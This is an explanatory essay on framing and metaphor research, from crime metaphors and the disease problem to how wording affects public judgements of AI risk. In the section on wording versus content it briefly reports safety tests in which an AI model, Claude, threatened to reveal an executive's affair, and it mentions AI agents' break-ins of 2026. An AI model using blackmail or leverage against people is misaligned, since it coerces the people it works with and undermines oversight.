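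In these newer figures, metaphor no longer has a larger effect than party. In the experiment with two options, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap of 22 points. Thibodeau and Boroditsky now estimate the effect of the metaphor at 5 to 7 points and the difference between Republicans and other people at 10 to 20. They add that they designed the materials to test whether one word could matter at all, not to maximize its effect.

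### What each design can show

Steen and colleagues thought that an experiment could not show that a metaphor had changed anyone's mind unless it measured people's opinions before they read the text. Thibodeau and Boroditsky answered, correctly, that random assignment makes this measurement unnecessary. If chance alone decides who reads which version, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the versions. Asking twice can also distort the second answer, because some people will repeat their first answer to seem consistent and others will change it because they suspect that the researcher wants them to.

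Random assignment to one of two metaphors cannot show which metaphor caused a difference in judgement. A gap between "beast" and "virus" could arise because "beast" makes people harsher, because "virus" makes them milder, or because both push in the same direction by different amounts. Separating these explanations requires a neutral text, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky doubt that anybody can write one. They asked 248 people to rate four opening sentences. On a 100-point scale of how severe each sentence made crime seem, "Crime is a problem" scored 58, "beast" 80 and "virus" 78. "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors for severity but was a much more ordinary way of talking. Replacing a metaphor with a literal phrase can therefore also change how severe crime seems or how ordinary the wording is.

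The same objection applies to their own earlier work. In their third experiment in 2011, the report described crime simply as "ravaging" the city. They used this version to estimate what people would think without a metaphor, and concluded that both metaphors had an influence. Four years later they wrote that deleting the metaphor produces a different text, not a neutral one. If so, nobody knows whether the effect comes from one metaphor, the other or both.

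Even if their doubts about the word "problem" are justified, Steen and colleagues' results still count against the original finding. The main comparison is between "beast" and "virus", which readers rated as about equally severe and equally metaphorical. This comparison does not need a neutral text, and Steen and colleagues also found no difference between the two words, at least when neighbourhood watch was counted as enforcement.

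### A replication in German

In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the first experiment, with its vivid phrases and open question. They analysed the answers of 115 students and graduates in Germany. Some had read that crime *is* a beast or a virus and others that it is *like* one, but this difference had no overall effect.

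Among the people who gave a clear answer, 19 of 44 beast readers (43%) and 10 of 41 virus readers (24%) favoured enforcement. Unlike the American students, most people in both groups wanted reform. Christmann and Göhring call the result a successful replication, with a p-value of 0.034 from a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. They had also set aside 30 answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they included these, as the original study had done, the gap shrank to 13 points and was no longer significant. The German result agrees with the original in direction and roughly in size, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

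A reader who looks up the replication record may get a more favourable impression of the evidence. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the German study, which it marks "successful", and omits Steen and colleagues' four experiments. According to the entry, the "successful" outcome comes from the study's abstract, which does not mention the one-tailed test or the 30 missing answers.

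### Who is open to influence

In the early American studies, 63% of the answers from Democrats and Independents matched the metaphor they had read, compared with 49% from Republicans. The 49% is what one would expect if the metaphor had no effect on Republicans. Christmann and Göhring suggest that people with firm political convictions resist metaphors that don't fit them. They also mention their own study of German politics, including the refugee crisis, in which metaphors influenced only people who knew little about the topic beforehand.

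Steen and colleagues offer a related explanation for their null results. Everybody has some idea of what crime is, so readers may not need a metaphor to make sense of a report about it. If so, a technology that few people understand would be a better subject than crime for testing the power of metaphor. Experiments that describe AI in different ways test this more directly than studies of crime can.

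### How large the effects are on average

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments and so depends less on any one disputed study. Sopory and Dillard, in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), found that metaphorical messages persuaded people slightly more than literal ones did, with an average correlation of $r = 0.07$. A correlation of this kind is easy to turn into percentages. Take two groups of equal size, one of which gets the metaphor, and suppose that half of all the people together end up agreeing with the message. The share who agree in each group is then:

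$50\% \pm \frac{r}{2} \times 100\% = 50\% \pm 3.5\%$

Among those who got the metaphor, 53.5% agree, compared with 46.5% of those who got the literal version. That seven-point difference could decide a close referendum but is too small to notice in conversation with friends. Van Stee's 2018 meta-analysis also found a small average advantage for metaphor.

Sopory and Dillard's seven-point average is close to the gap in the experiment with patrols and education, but the two figures measure different effects. The average shows whether people find a message more convincing when it contains a metaphor. The crime experiments test whether two metaphors lead people to different conclusions. A speaker's choice of metaphor could therefore matter a good deal even if using metaphor in general made no difference.

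Averages also hide differences between metaphors. Sopory and Dillard found stronger effects when the metaphor was new, came early in the message and concerned a subject the audience already knew. The finding about early placement agrees with Thibodeau and Boroditsky's fifth experiment. The finding about familiar subjects is harder to reconcile with the German finding that only people who knew little were influenced. People may need to know enough about a subject to see the point of the comparison, but not so much that they have settled views about it, though nobody in this dispute tested that explanation.

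Political metaphors also often extend beyond single words. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled experiments on political topics and separated metaphors that consist of particular words from metaphors that supply the idea behind a whole message. Swapping "beast" for "virus" in one sentence belongs to the first kind. A politician who declares a war on drugs and then speaks for years of enemies and victories is doing something closer to the second.

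*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review covering 109 items, compared studies that infer the effects of metaphors from political texts with studies that measure how audiences respond. The metaphors in the text studies were typically more negative and more extreme, and more often came from real life. Experiments may therefore underestimate the effects of the metaphors that people worry about most, although analysing a text cannot show that it changed anyone's mind.

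The criminologist George Kelling's account of a police investigation, which Thibodeau and Boroditsky retell, has the same weakness. A serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months while the police, who wanted to set a trap, withheld information that might have helped the community protect itself. Kelling blamed the idea that police work is a hunt. He may be right, but officers who had never thought of themselves as hunters might also have withheld the information to catch a suspect.

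### The disease problem

A frame can change judgement without any metaphor. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as deaths.

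| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die (78%) |

The gamble saves as many people on average as the certain option does:

$\frac{1}{3} \times 600 + \frac{2}{3} \times 0 = 200 \text{ saved}$

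The wording about deaths gives the same result, because the expected number of deaths is

$\frac{1}{3} \times 0 + \frac{2}{3} \times 600 = 400$

and 400 deaths out of 600 leave 200 survivors. Since the averages are equal, a person can reasonably prefer either option, depending on how they feel about risk. It is much harder to defend preferring the certain option under one wording and the gamble under the other. If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the two certain options are the same programme, and so are the two gambles. Yet support for the certain option fell from 72% to 22%.

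Kahneman and Tversky explained this with their prospect theory. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each further life adds a little less to the judgement than the one before. If $v(x)$ is how good or bad an outcome feels, then $v(200) > \frac{1}{3}v(600)$. Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people take the certain gain. For the same reason, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the certain loss looks worse than a two-thirds chance of the greater one, and people gamble. (This sketch leaves out the theory's account of how people weigh probabilities.) The wording sets the starting point, because "saved" suggests counting from all 600 being dead and "die" suggests counting from all 600 being alive.

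The effect has held up far better than that of the crime metaphor. The Many Labs project (Klein et al., 2014) repeated a set of classic experiments in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found the effect again at roughly half its original size. The original gap was 50 percentage points, so even half of it is much larger than any gap in the dispute over the beast and virus metaphors. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on risky choices, with nearly 30,000 participants, found a small to moderate effect overall, though many of those experiments departed from the original design.

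Some psychologists doubt that readers treat the two wordings as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" can mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. Someone who reads the sentences this way has good reason to prefer the certain option in the first case and avoid it in the second. Mandel (2014) reported that the effect went away when the text specified exact numbers, but Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) found that it survived when they removed the ambiguity. The gap between the groups is well established, but psychologists still disagree about how much of it comes from faulty reasoning.

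### Same facts or different facts

The disease problem is an example of **equivalence framing**, which presents the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. Most arguments about public issues instead involve **emphasis framing**, which stresses one true consideration over another, so audiences receive different information. The two newspaper stories about image generators, one about illustrators who lose commissions and one about shops that can now afford pictures, differ in emphasis.

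In a well-known experiment on emphasis, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed students one of two television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report presented the rally as a question of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies and make speeches.

This does not show that the students were irrational, since free speech and public order both matter, and someone who has just heard about the danger of violence has a reason to think about it. The effect of emphasis framing is often hard to distinguish from the ordinary effect of hearing an argument. Such effects are therefore less troubling than the effect in the disease problem, and they are poor evidence that wording alone changes judgement.

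The crime metaphors don't fit either type neatly. "Beast" and "virus" are not logically equivalent, but neither word adds a fact about Addison. A reader who favors a different policy because of the murder rate has learned something, but one who does so because of the word "virus" has learned something only if the writer chose it because crime in Addison really does spread from person to person. Similarly, a person who calls a new technology a virus may be passing on knowledge of how it behaves or may just be trying to alarm people, and the listener often cannot tell which.

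### When people hear the other side

In most framing experiments, each participant sees only one frame, whereas people who follow a public debate usually hear several. Chong and Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), gave participants different combinations of frames, including opposing ones, on questions such as limits to urban growth. When participants saw strong frames on both sides, the effects tended to cancel out. The strength of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, and a weak frame could backfire when a strong one opposed it.

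They called a frame strong if an audience found it convincing, which they tested beforehand on other people. Their finding therefore does not explain what makes a frame strong. It does suggest that repeating a poor comparison is not enough if opponents have a better one. It is less reassuring about debates in which only one side is organised, or in which the two sides have different audiences.

The timing of frames also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the message they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Two frames that would have cancelled out if heard together can therefore push opinion first one way and then the other.

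Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, found medium-sized effects on attitudes, much weaker effects on behaviour, and smaller effects on attitudes when people encountered competing frames. A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation, which is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% support on a question that splits people evenly. This is considerably larger than the seven-point effect found for metaphor, probably because many of the framing experiments gave people different arguments as well as different words.

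Researchers disagree about how long such effects last, partly because few experiments measure them more than once. Druckman and Nelson (2003) found that the effect of newspaper articles about campaign finance had disappeared after ten days, and that talking with people who had read the opposing article also removed it. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011) measured opinions immediately and after a day, a week and two weeks. Some of the framing effect they tested remained after two weeks, especially among people with moderate political knowledge. In the crime experiments, people gave their opinion of Addison only once, within minutes of reading about it.

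## How descriptions of AI affect the risk people see in it

Many people know less about AI than about crime, so descriptions of AI might influence them more than descriptions of crime do. Whether this happens depends partly on what people look for when they judge a danger.

### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, how controllable and how deadly each one seemed. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and in *Perception of Risk* (1987) Slovic summarised them in two dimensions. *Dread* is high when people think a hazard is uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. *Unknown risk* is high when a hazard seems new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. The two are largely independent, so a hazard can score high on both, on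 neither or on only one:

| | Less dreaded | More dreaded |
|---|---|---|
| **Less known** | Microwave ovens | Radioactive waste |
| **Better known** | Bicycles | Nuclear weapons |

Laypeople wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded. Experts' risk ratings followed expected annual deaths much more closely than laypeople's did.

A comparison could change where people place AI on either dimension. Likening AI to nuclear weapons implies that it could kill many people, but not that it is poorly understood, because people know what nuclear weapons do. Calling AI an alien mainly implies that nobody understands it.

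*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) used Slovic's method to compare generative AI with six other digital hazards, such as malware. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rated each hazard on nine scales. Generative AI was the only hazard that scored high both on dread and on how unknown it seemed. Malware, phishing and identity theft also scored high on dread, so generative AI differed from the rest mainly in how unknown it seemed.

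Yet when the same people rated each hazard's overall risk, they gave generative AI and ordinary internet browsing the lowest scores. For every hazard, people who felt more dread also saw more risk, but how unknown the hazard seemed made little difference. If that holds more widely, a description that makes AI seem stranger won't necessarily make it seem more dangerous.

The low rating may also reflect how Carbone and colleagues described the hazards. Phishing and identity theft are crimes by definition. The researchers defined generative AI as a technology that can produce original text, images and video, and named ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. Participants were therefore comparing crimes with a product many may have found useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a pattern found for many technologies, in which people tend to see less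 risk in the ones they consider more beneficial.

Slovic's two dimensions do not fit every hazard equally well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied nine standard measures to Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension, separate from dread. Carbone and colleagues counted both as dread, and report that this fitted their data acceptably. Separating control from dread could still matter for AI, because many warnings about it concern loss of control, and a person can think a system is hard to control without thinking it deadly.

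### The hazards that come to mind

Visschers, Meertens and colleagues (2007), in *How does the general public evaluate risk information?*, interviewed people individually and in groups about six risks. Participants often brought up other risks without prompting, and these associations played a prominent part in how they judged the risk under discussion. A survey then confirmed that people relate unknown risks to known ones.

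The survey also found that people's choice of known risks depended more on what kind of thing the unknown risk was (its "semantic category") than on how dangerous it seemed or its particular characteristics. On this account, somebody who hears about a new food additive thinks of other additives, even if its danger is closer to that of some sport. Trench and Minervino similarly found that surface resemblance helped people recall a film.

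Experts who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually do so because they think the dangers are similarly large. If Visschers and colleagues are right, few listeners would make that comparison on their own. Most would think first of computers and robots, and would see in AI whatever dangers they associate with those. But the two studies did not vary which hazard came to mind, so they give stronger evidence that people make such associations than that the associations change how dangerous something seems.

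### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng and colleagues' survey of metaphors fits this prediction fairly well. They recruited about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. Software grouped answers with similar meanings into 50 clusters, which the researchers discussed and merged into 20. The table shows some of the largest clusters and most of those whose share changed clearly.

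| AI is like a... | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | None clear |
| Brain | 10% | None clear |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Mirror | 4% | Fell |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Synthesizer (something that combines elements) | 3% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
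| Thief | 0.5% | None clear |

None of the 20 groups is a weapon. Americans may still have seen danger in AI, because the question was how AI *works*, and someone who feared AI as much as nuclear war might still say it works like a calculator. Fear does appear in some groups. The robots include the Terminator, and one person who named an animal chose a tame wolf, "really cool but has potential to be dangerous".

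To measure how human-like each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model that predicts missing words. They replaced "AI" in the sentence with a blank and compared the probabilities of different pronouns:

$A = \log \dfrac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$

"He is a teacher" is much more likely than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. A second measure compared each answer with lists of words that people associate with warmth and competence. By that measure, warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%.

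The warmth scores need some caution because the method classed answers such as "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm. Mistakes like these may cancel out over thousands of answers, and they would not obviously produce a rising trend, but they make the scores of individual metaphors hard to trust. The rise in human-like metaphors is easier to believe because it is also visible in the names of the groups. "Teacher" and "friend" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common.

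These metaphors predict trust in AI less well than the paper's abstract suggests. The statistical model that explains 21% of the variation in trust also includes age, gender, race, date and use of AI tools, which together account for 12% on their own. The 20 metaphors add 3 percentage points, and warmth, competence and human-likeness add another 6. For willingness to adopt AI, the metaphors add only 2 points. People who used AI more also trusted it more, and their use of AI predicted trust better than any metaphor did.

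Human-like metaphors don't always go with trust. Women and non-binary people used more of them than men did, yet trusted AI less. "Thief" is a human-like metaphor and predicted low trust, although only 57 people used it. Trust seems to depend a good deal on what kind of person people compare AI to.

### Caution in the news

Americans should have become warier of AI if they took their view of it straight from the news. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analysed 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI, and the other 4,000 came from the same search but were mainly about something else. Two language models read each article and identified its moral, the lesson a reader would draw from it.

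Compared with articles from the other regions, North American articles about AI more often had morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, and less often about progress, prosperity or cooperation. They were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for whether an article's tone was negative, neutral or positive, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that the gap mostly reflects a general habit of negative reporting in North America rather than a special worry about AI.

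The adjustment probably overstates that point. The same models labeled both the moral and the tone of each article, and a warning about AI often sounds negative because it is a warning, so removing the effect of tone also removes some of the caution. The articles on other subjects are better evidence for the conclusion. In North America, the estimated probability of a negative tone was 41% for those articles and 33% for articles about AI, so AI was covered less negatively than other news. In the other three regions, at most 15% of AI coverage was negative.

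Americans' metaphors for AI grew warmer during much of the same period, despite this coverage. The two trends don't strictly conflict, because a news story's moral is different from a metaphor and the people in Cheng and colleagues' survey may not have read these newspapers. But the trends are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public simply absorbs whatever the news implies. One possible reason for the warming is that millions of people first used a chatbot in those months. Both sets of data end before the AI agents' break-ins of 2026, and the warming may well have stopped since.

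### The case against human-like wording

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, to see whether anyone would still believe it understood something.

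McDermott worried about researchers fooling themselves, and later critics extended the complaint to what the public reads. Inie, Zukerman and Bender took up his phrase in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (2026) and argued for more accurate names. "Hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, is a common target because it may suggest that the program perceives things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar argument by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. For example, people can say that a system's output contains the answer instead of saying that the system knows it.

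Descriptions of AI as a thinking agent may be less common in the news than their critics fear. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets and finds that such descriptions are present but not dominant. They vary more between outlets than between regions.

The critics are right that "the model knows" can be inaccurate, but the phrase may not change what readers believe. The critics also predict opposite effects on perceived risk. Readers who think a chatbot understands medicine may trust it too much and see too little danger, while those who think it has intentions may worry that it will escape human control. If both effects occur, they could cancel out in an average, so researchers need to ask about trust, control and responsibility separately.

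### An experiment with verbs

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans without a background in computing, and 815 remained after a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages drawn from three published articles.

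The articles described either large language models or recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as Netflix. The researchers edited each set into a human-like version and a plain version with the same substance. They counted a phrase as human-like if it used a verb that people associate with human activity or made the AI the one who acts. For example, "AI is crafting content" meets both criteria, while "AI is being used to produce content" meets neither. In one article, the human-like version says nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version says nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

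For each question, the researchers compared how much the two groups had changed:

$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{human-like}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{plain}}$

Suppose agreement that humans may lose control of AI rises by 0.3 points on a five-point scale in one group and by 0.2 in the other. The estimated effect of the wording is then 0.1 points, because any change that comes from simply reading about AI occurs in both groups.

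An ordinary significance test cannot show that an effect is absent, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$BF_{10} = \dfrac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{an effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}$

A ratio of 5 means that the results were five times as probable if the wording made a difference as if it made none. A ratio of one fifth means the reverse, and researchers usually invert it and write $BF_{01} = 5$. By convention, a value between one third and 3 is inconclusive.

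When the results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including responsibility for harms, loss of control, the effectiveness of safety testing and AI's overall impact on society. The evidence was inconclusive on the thirteenth, whether AI will teach as well as human teachers in 10 to 20 years. The researchers also asked people to describe a conversation with a chatbot, to test whether reading human-like descriptions of AI led them to describe it in human-like terms themselves. For the texts about language models, they found strong evidence that it did not.

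The results for language models alone are less decisive. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five, and there was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers. The inconclusive outcomes included loss of control and how much responsibility belongs to the AI itself. Critics of human-like wording would most expect a difference on those two questions, and they mostly write about chatbots.

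### Did the experiment miss something?

To check whether half an hour of reading could change people's minds about AI at all, Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group, of 97 people, three articles about its dangers. The articles covered catastrophic risks, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to warn about the technology, and tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive ($BF_{10} = 147{,}324$) and became less confident in safety testing ($BF_{10} = 36.87$). A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change, but with only 97 people, a factor above 100,000 requires a fairly large change, very roughly half the standard deviation of individual changes.

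The result on safety testing is less certain than it appears, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading and compared this group only with its own earlier answers. If the later questions tended to draw less confident answers, people would seem to have changed their minds when they had not. The question about society was the same both times, so its result is more convincing, although some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

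The evidence suggested that the articles did not change how much people blamed users and developers, or whether they expected AI to replace human work. The result for loss of control, a central subject of the articles, was inconclusive.

Opinions about AI can therefore change within one session, but human-like wording did not clearly change them. Hou and colleagues could still have missed a small effect. Their main comparison was between 366 people who read human-like texts and 352 who read plain ones. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about ten percentage points, and slightly less than an even chance of detecting the seven-point gap that Sopory and Dillard found for metaphors in general. These figures are only a rough guide, because Hou and colleagues mostly used scales and measured changes. A Bayes factor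 doesn't solve this problem, because it tests "no effect" against effects of the size the researchers thought plausible, though varying that assumption by half in either direction made little difference to their results.

The reading test may also have biased the comparison. Each of the four main groups began with 200 people. Among those who read about language models, the test excluded 25 people who read the human-like description and 38 who read the plain one. That difference could be due to chance, but if the plain description was harder to follow, the people who remained in the two groups were not quite alike.

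Nearly nine in ten participants had used a chatbot. Someone who has used ChatGPT for months has better evidence about it than the verb an article uses to describe it, and may reasonably disregard the wording.

### Names and labels

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues showed 954 people either human-like or plain descriptions of invented AI products. Overall, people were no more likely to trust products described in human-like terms, though the type of product made some difference. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) compared calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" with calling it "reliable" and also found no overall effect on people's judgements.

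*"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022) reports two studies, of 397 and 622 people, in which Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues changed only the name of a decision-making system. The name affected how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

These findings are compatible. Participants in Langer and colleagues' studies had little information besides the name, whereas Hou and colleagues' participants had several pages of explanation. A name, unlike a verb, also tells people what kind of thing they are dealing with. If Visschers and colleagues are right that people look for associations within a category, "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" should bring different associations to mind. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would mean that wording matters most in headlines, product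 names and survey questions, where people read little else.

### Warnings of extinction and present harms

Some critics say that warnings that AI could wipe out humanity distract people from harms that already occur, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim about emphasis framing with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

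The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, people were in any case more concerned about immediate risks such as job loss and discrimination than about the end of humanity. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

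With a sample this large, the experiments would probably have detected any sizeable loss of concern, so they are good evidence against the claim that members of the public can only worry about one kind of AI risk at a time. But many critics are thinking of legislators, journalists and funders, who have limited time and resources. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend that morning on discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot show how committees divide their time, because survey respondents can say they are very concerned about both risks.

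*Between AI fear and digital agency*, a survey experiment with 1,800 people, found that political content about generative AI made participants more sensitive to its risks, especially if they knew little about AI. People who were less familiar with the technology were also more fearful in general. The stronger effect on less knowledgeable people agrees with Christmann and Göhring's finding that metaphors influenced only those who knew little about the subject.

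### Wording or content

When people read about AI once, the content of the text seems to affect their views considerably more than whether its verbs are human-like. Three articles about danger changed people's view of AI's place in society, and headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about one. Several pages of human-like wording had no clear effect on anything measured, and an effect of ten points or more looks unlikely.

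That comparison slightly favors content over wording. Hou and colleagues chose alarming articles for the fifth group but edited neutral ones for the other four, so they compared a strong change in content with a mild change in wording. They also left the human-like language in the alarming articles. One article describes how Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. A reporter could describe the same test as a program producing text that contained a threat, and readers might find that less frightening. A sixth group given plainly worded versions of the alarming articles would have shown how much of the fear came from the facts and how much from the wording.

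Comparisons such as "AI is like a nuclear weapon" are harder to classify because they change both the wording and the content of an article. Changing "think" to "compute" leaves an article's claims more or less the same, but comparing AI to a nuclear weapon adds a claim about how much damage it could do. The alarming articles included a comparison with nuclear weapons, but they contained so much other material that its effect can't be separated from the rest.

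Researchers could test the effect of comparisons by giving everyone the same description of an AI system, then telling one group that it resembles a nuclear weapon, telling another that it resembles electricity, and giving a third no comparison. They could then measure dread and unknown risk separately. Such experiments are scarce. Studies of the "arms race" frame come closest, but that frame describes the competition to build AI rather than AI itself.

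Experiments on repeated exposure would be useful too. Participants finished Hou and colleagues' study in 38 minutes on average, but many people have been hearing for years that chatbots think, learn and hallucinate. A small effect could build up with repetition, or it could fade as people use chatbots and see how the chatbots behave.

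## How a new technology comes to be judged as an old one

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a foreigner on a first visit to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. He expects another building, but the university is the way everything he has seen is organised. Ryle called this a *category mistake* because the visitor had put the university in the wrong logical type. He argued that philosophers made the same mistake when they treated the mind as one more thing alongside the body.

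Someone who thinks a whale is a fish has made a more ordinary mistake. The claim makes sense, and anyone can disprove it by looking for gills. Searching Oxford more thoroughly can't settle the visitor's question, because the question itself is confused.

In misclassification, someone mistakes one kind of thing for another and applies the wrong rule to it. Suppose a fisheries officer treats whales as fish and gives whalers a quota designed for a species that lays millions of eggs a year. That species can replace a large catch quickly, but a whale bears a single calf every few years. The officer has made a factual mistake about whether whales reproduce fast enough for the quota to be safe.

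People who complain of a "category error" about technology usually mean that something has been misclassified. "A telephone is not a telegraph" and "a chatbot is not a search engine" are both meaningful claims, and whether they are right depends on how the technology works and the purpose of the rule being applied. The kind of category mistake Ryle described also occurs, for example when someone who has seen the cables, routers and servers asks to see the internet, but it rarely causes a legal dispute. The complaint that a program cannot "understand" anything is harder to classify, because some philosophers think the word makes no sense when applied to a program, while others think evidence about the program could settle whether it understands.

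### The argument in steps

People who put a new technology under an old rule usually reason like this:

1. The new thing resembles the members of class $C$.
2. Rule $R$ works for $C$ because its members have property $P$.
3. So $R$ will work for the new thing.

The conclusion depends on a further premise, that the new thing has $P$. People seldom state it, because the resemblance makes it seem obvious.

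The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig analysed an example in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). Laws against selling pornography to children work in shops because shopkeepers can see who is a child, and children can't easily disguise their age. A website resembles a shop in that it sells things to customers. But the websites of the 1990s received the same request whether a child or an adult had sent it, so their owners couldn't tell which customers were under the age limit.

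The first step is nearly always true, so it establishes little. Whales and fish, for example, both have fins, have similar shapes and live in the ocean. It is more useful to check whether the shared features include $P$.

The second step is the hardest to check, because rule-makers seldom state which property a rule depends on. The text of the rule and the reasons people gave for it are some help, as are difficult cases within the old class. For example, when shopkeepers cannot judge a customer's age by eye, they ask for a document, which suggests that the age limit depends on the seller knowing the customer's age, not on the customer being in the shop. A rule can also depend on several properties at once.

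The third step requires examining the new thing. This is often the easiest check for someone who knows how the technology works.

If the new technology lacks $P$, the argument fails, but the rule may still be justified because something else may serve the same purpose as $P$. According to Lessig, the United States Supreme Court found in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) that online age checks were so costly that the Constitution prohibited the government from requiring them. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to verify their visitors' ages. Websites still couldn't see their visitors, but by then they had other ways to check their ages.

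Nobody else can check a judge's reasoning until someone says which resemblance mattered. Some lawyers would still object to the demand that anyone name $P$. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* describes a traditional view of legal analogy, in which a lawyer compares one example with another without stating or presupposing a general rule. An experienced judge may well classify a new device correctly this way, much as a doctor may recognise an illness before being able to say why.

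### The label that comes first

Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001), in *What Is It?*, studied how people classify a product that fits two categories. They showed 128 American undergraduates two advertisements for a digital camera, in random order. None of the 40 students in a pretest had ever used or seen one. The advertisements had the same photograph and main text, but one said that the product worked like a camera and the other that it worked like a scanner. Students marked on the plan of an electronics shop where they would look for the product, half of them after seeing one advertisement and half after seeing both.

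A second experiment, with 83 students, used advertisements that specified how the new product resembled each old one. The new product *took* pictures like a camera and *processed* them like a scanner. The table shows how many students in each group would have looked for it among the cameras.

| | Camera advertisement first | Scanner advertisement first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, after one advertisement | 74% | 32% |
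| Experiment 1, after both | 59% | 35% |
| Experiment 2, after one advertisement | 66% | 25% |
| Experiment 2, after both | 57% | 31% |

The large gaps after one advertisement are to be expected, since the students had heard of only one category. But in the first experiment, a gap remained even after everyone had read the same two descriptions. The first description still had more influence than the second, although the second was fresher in their minds. The statistical evidence for this is thin, with a reported $z$ of 1.99 against the usual threshold of 1.96.

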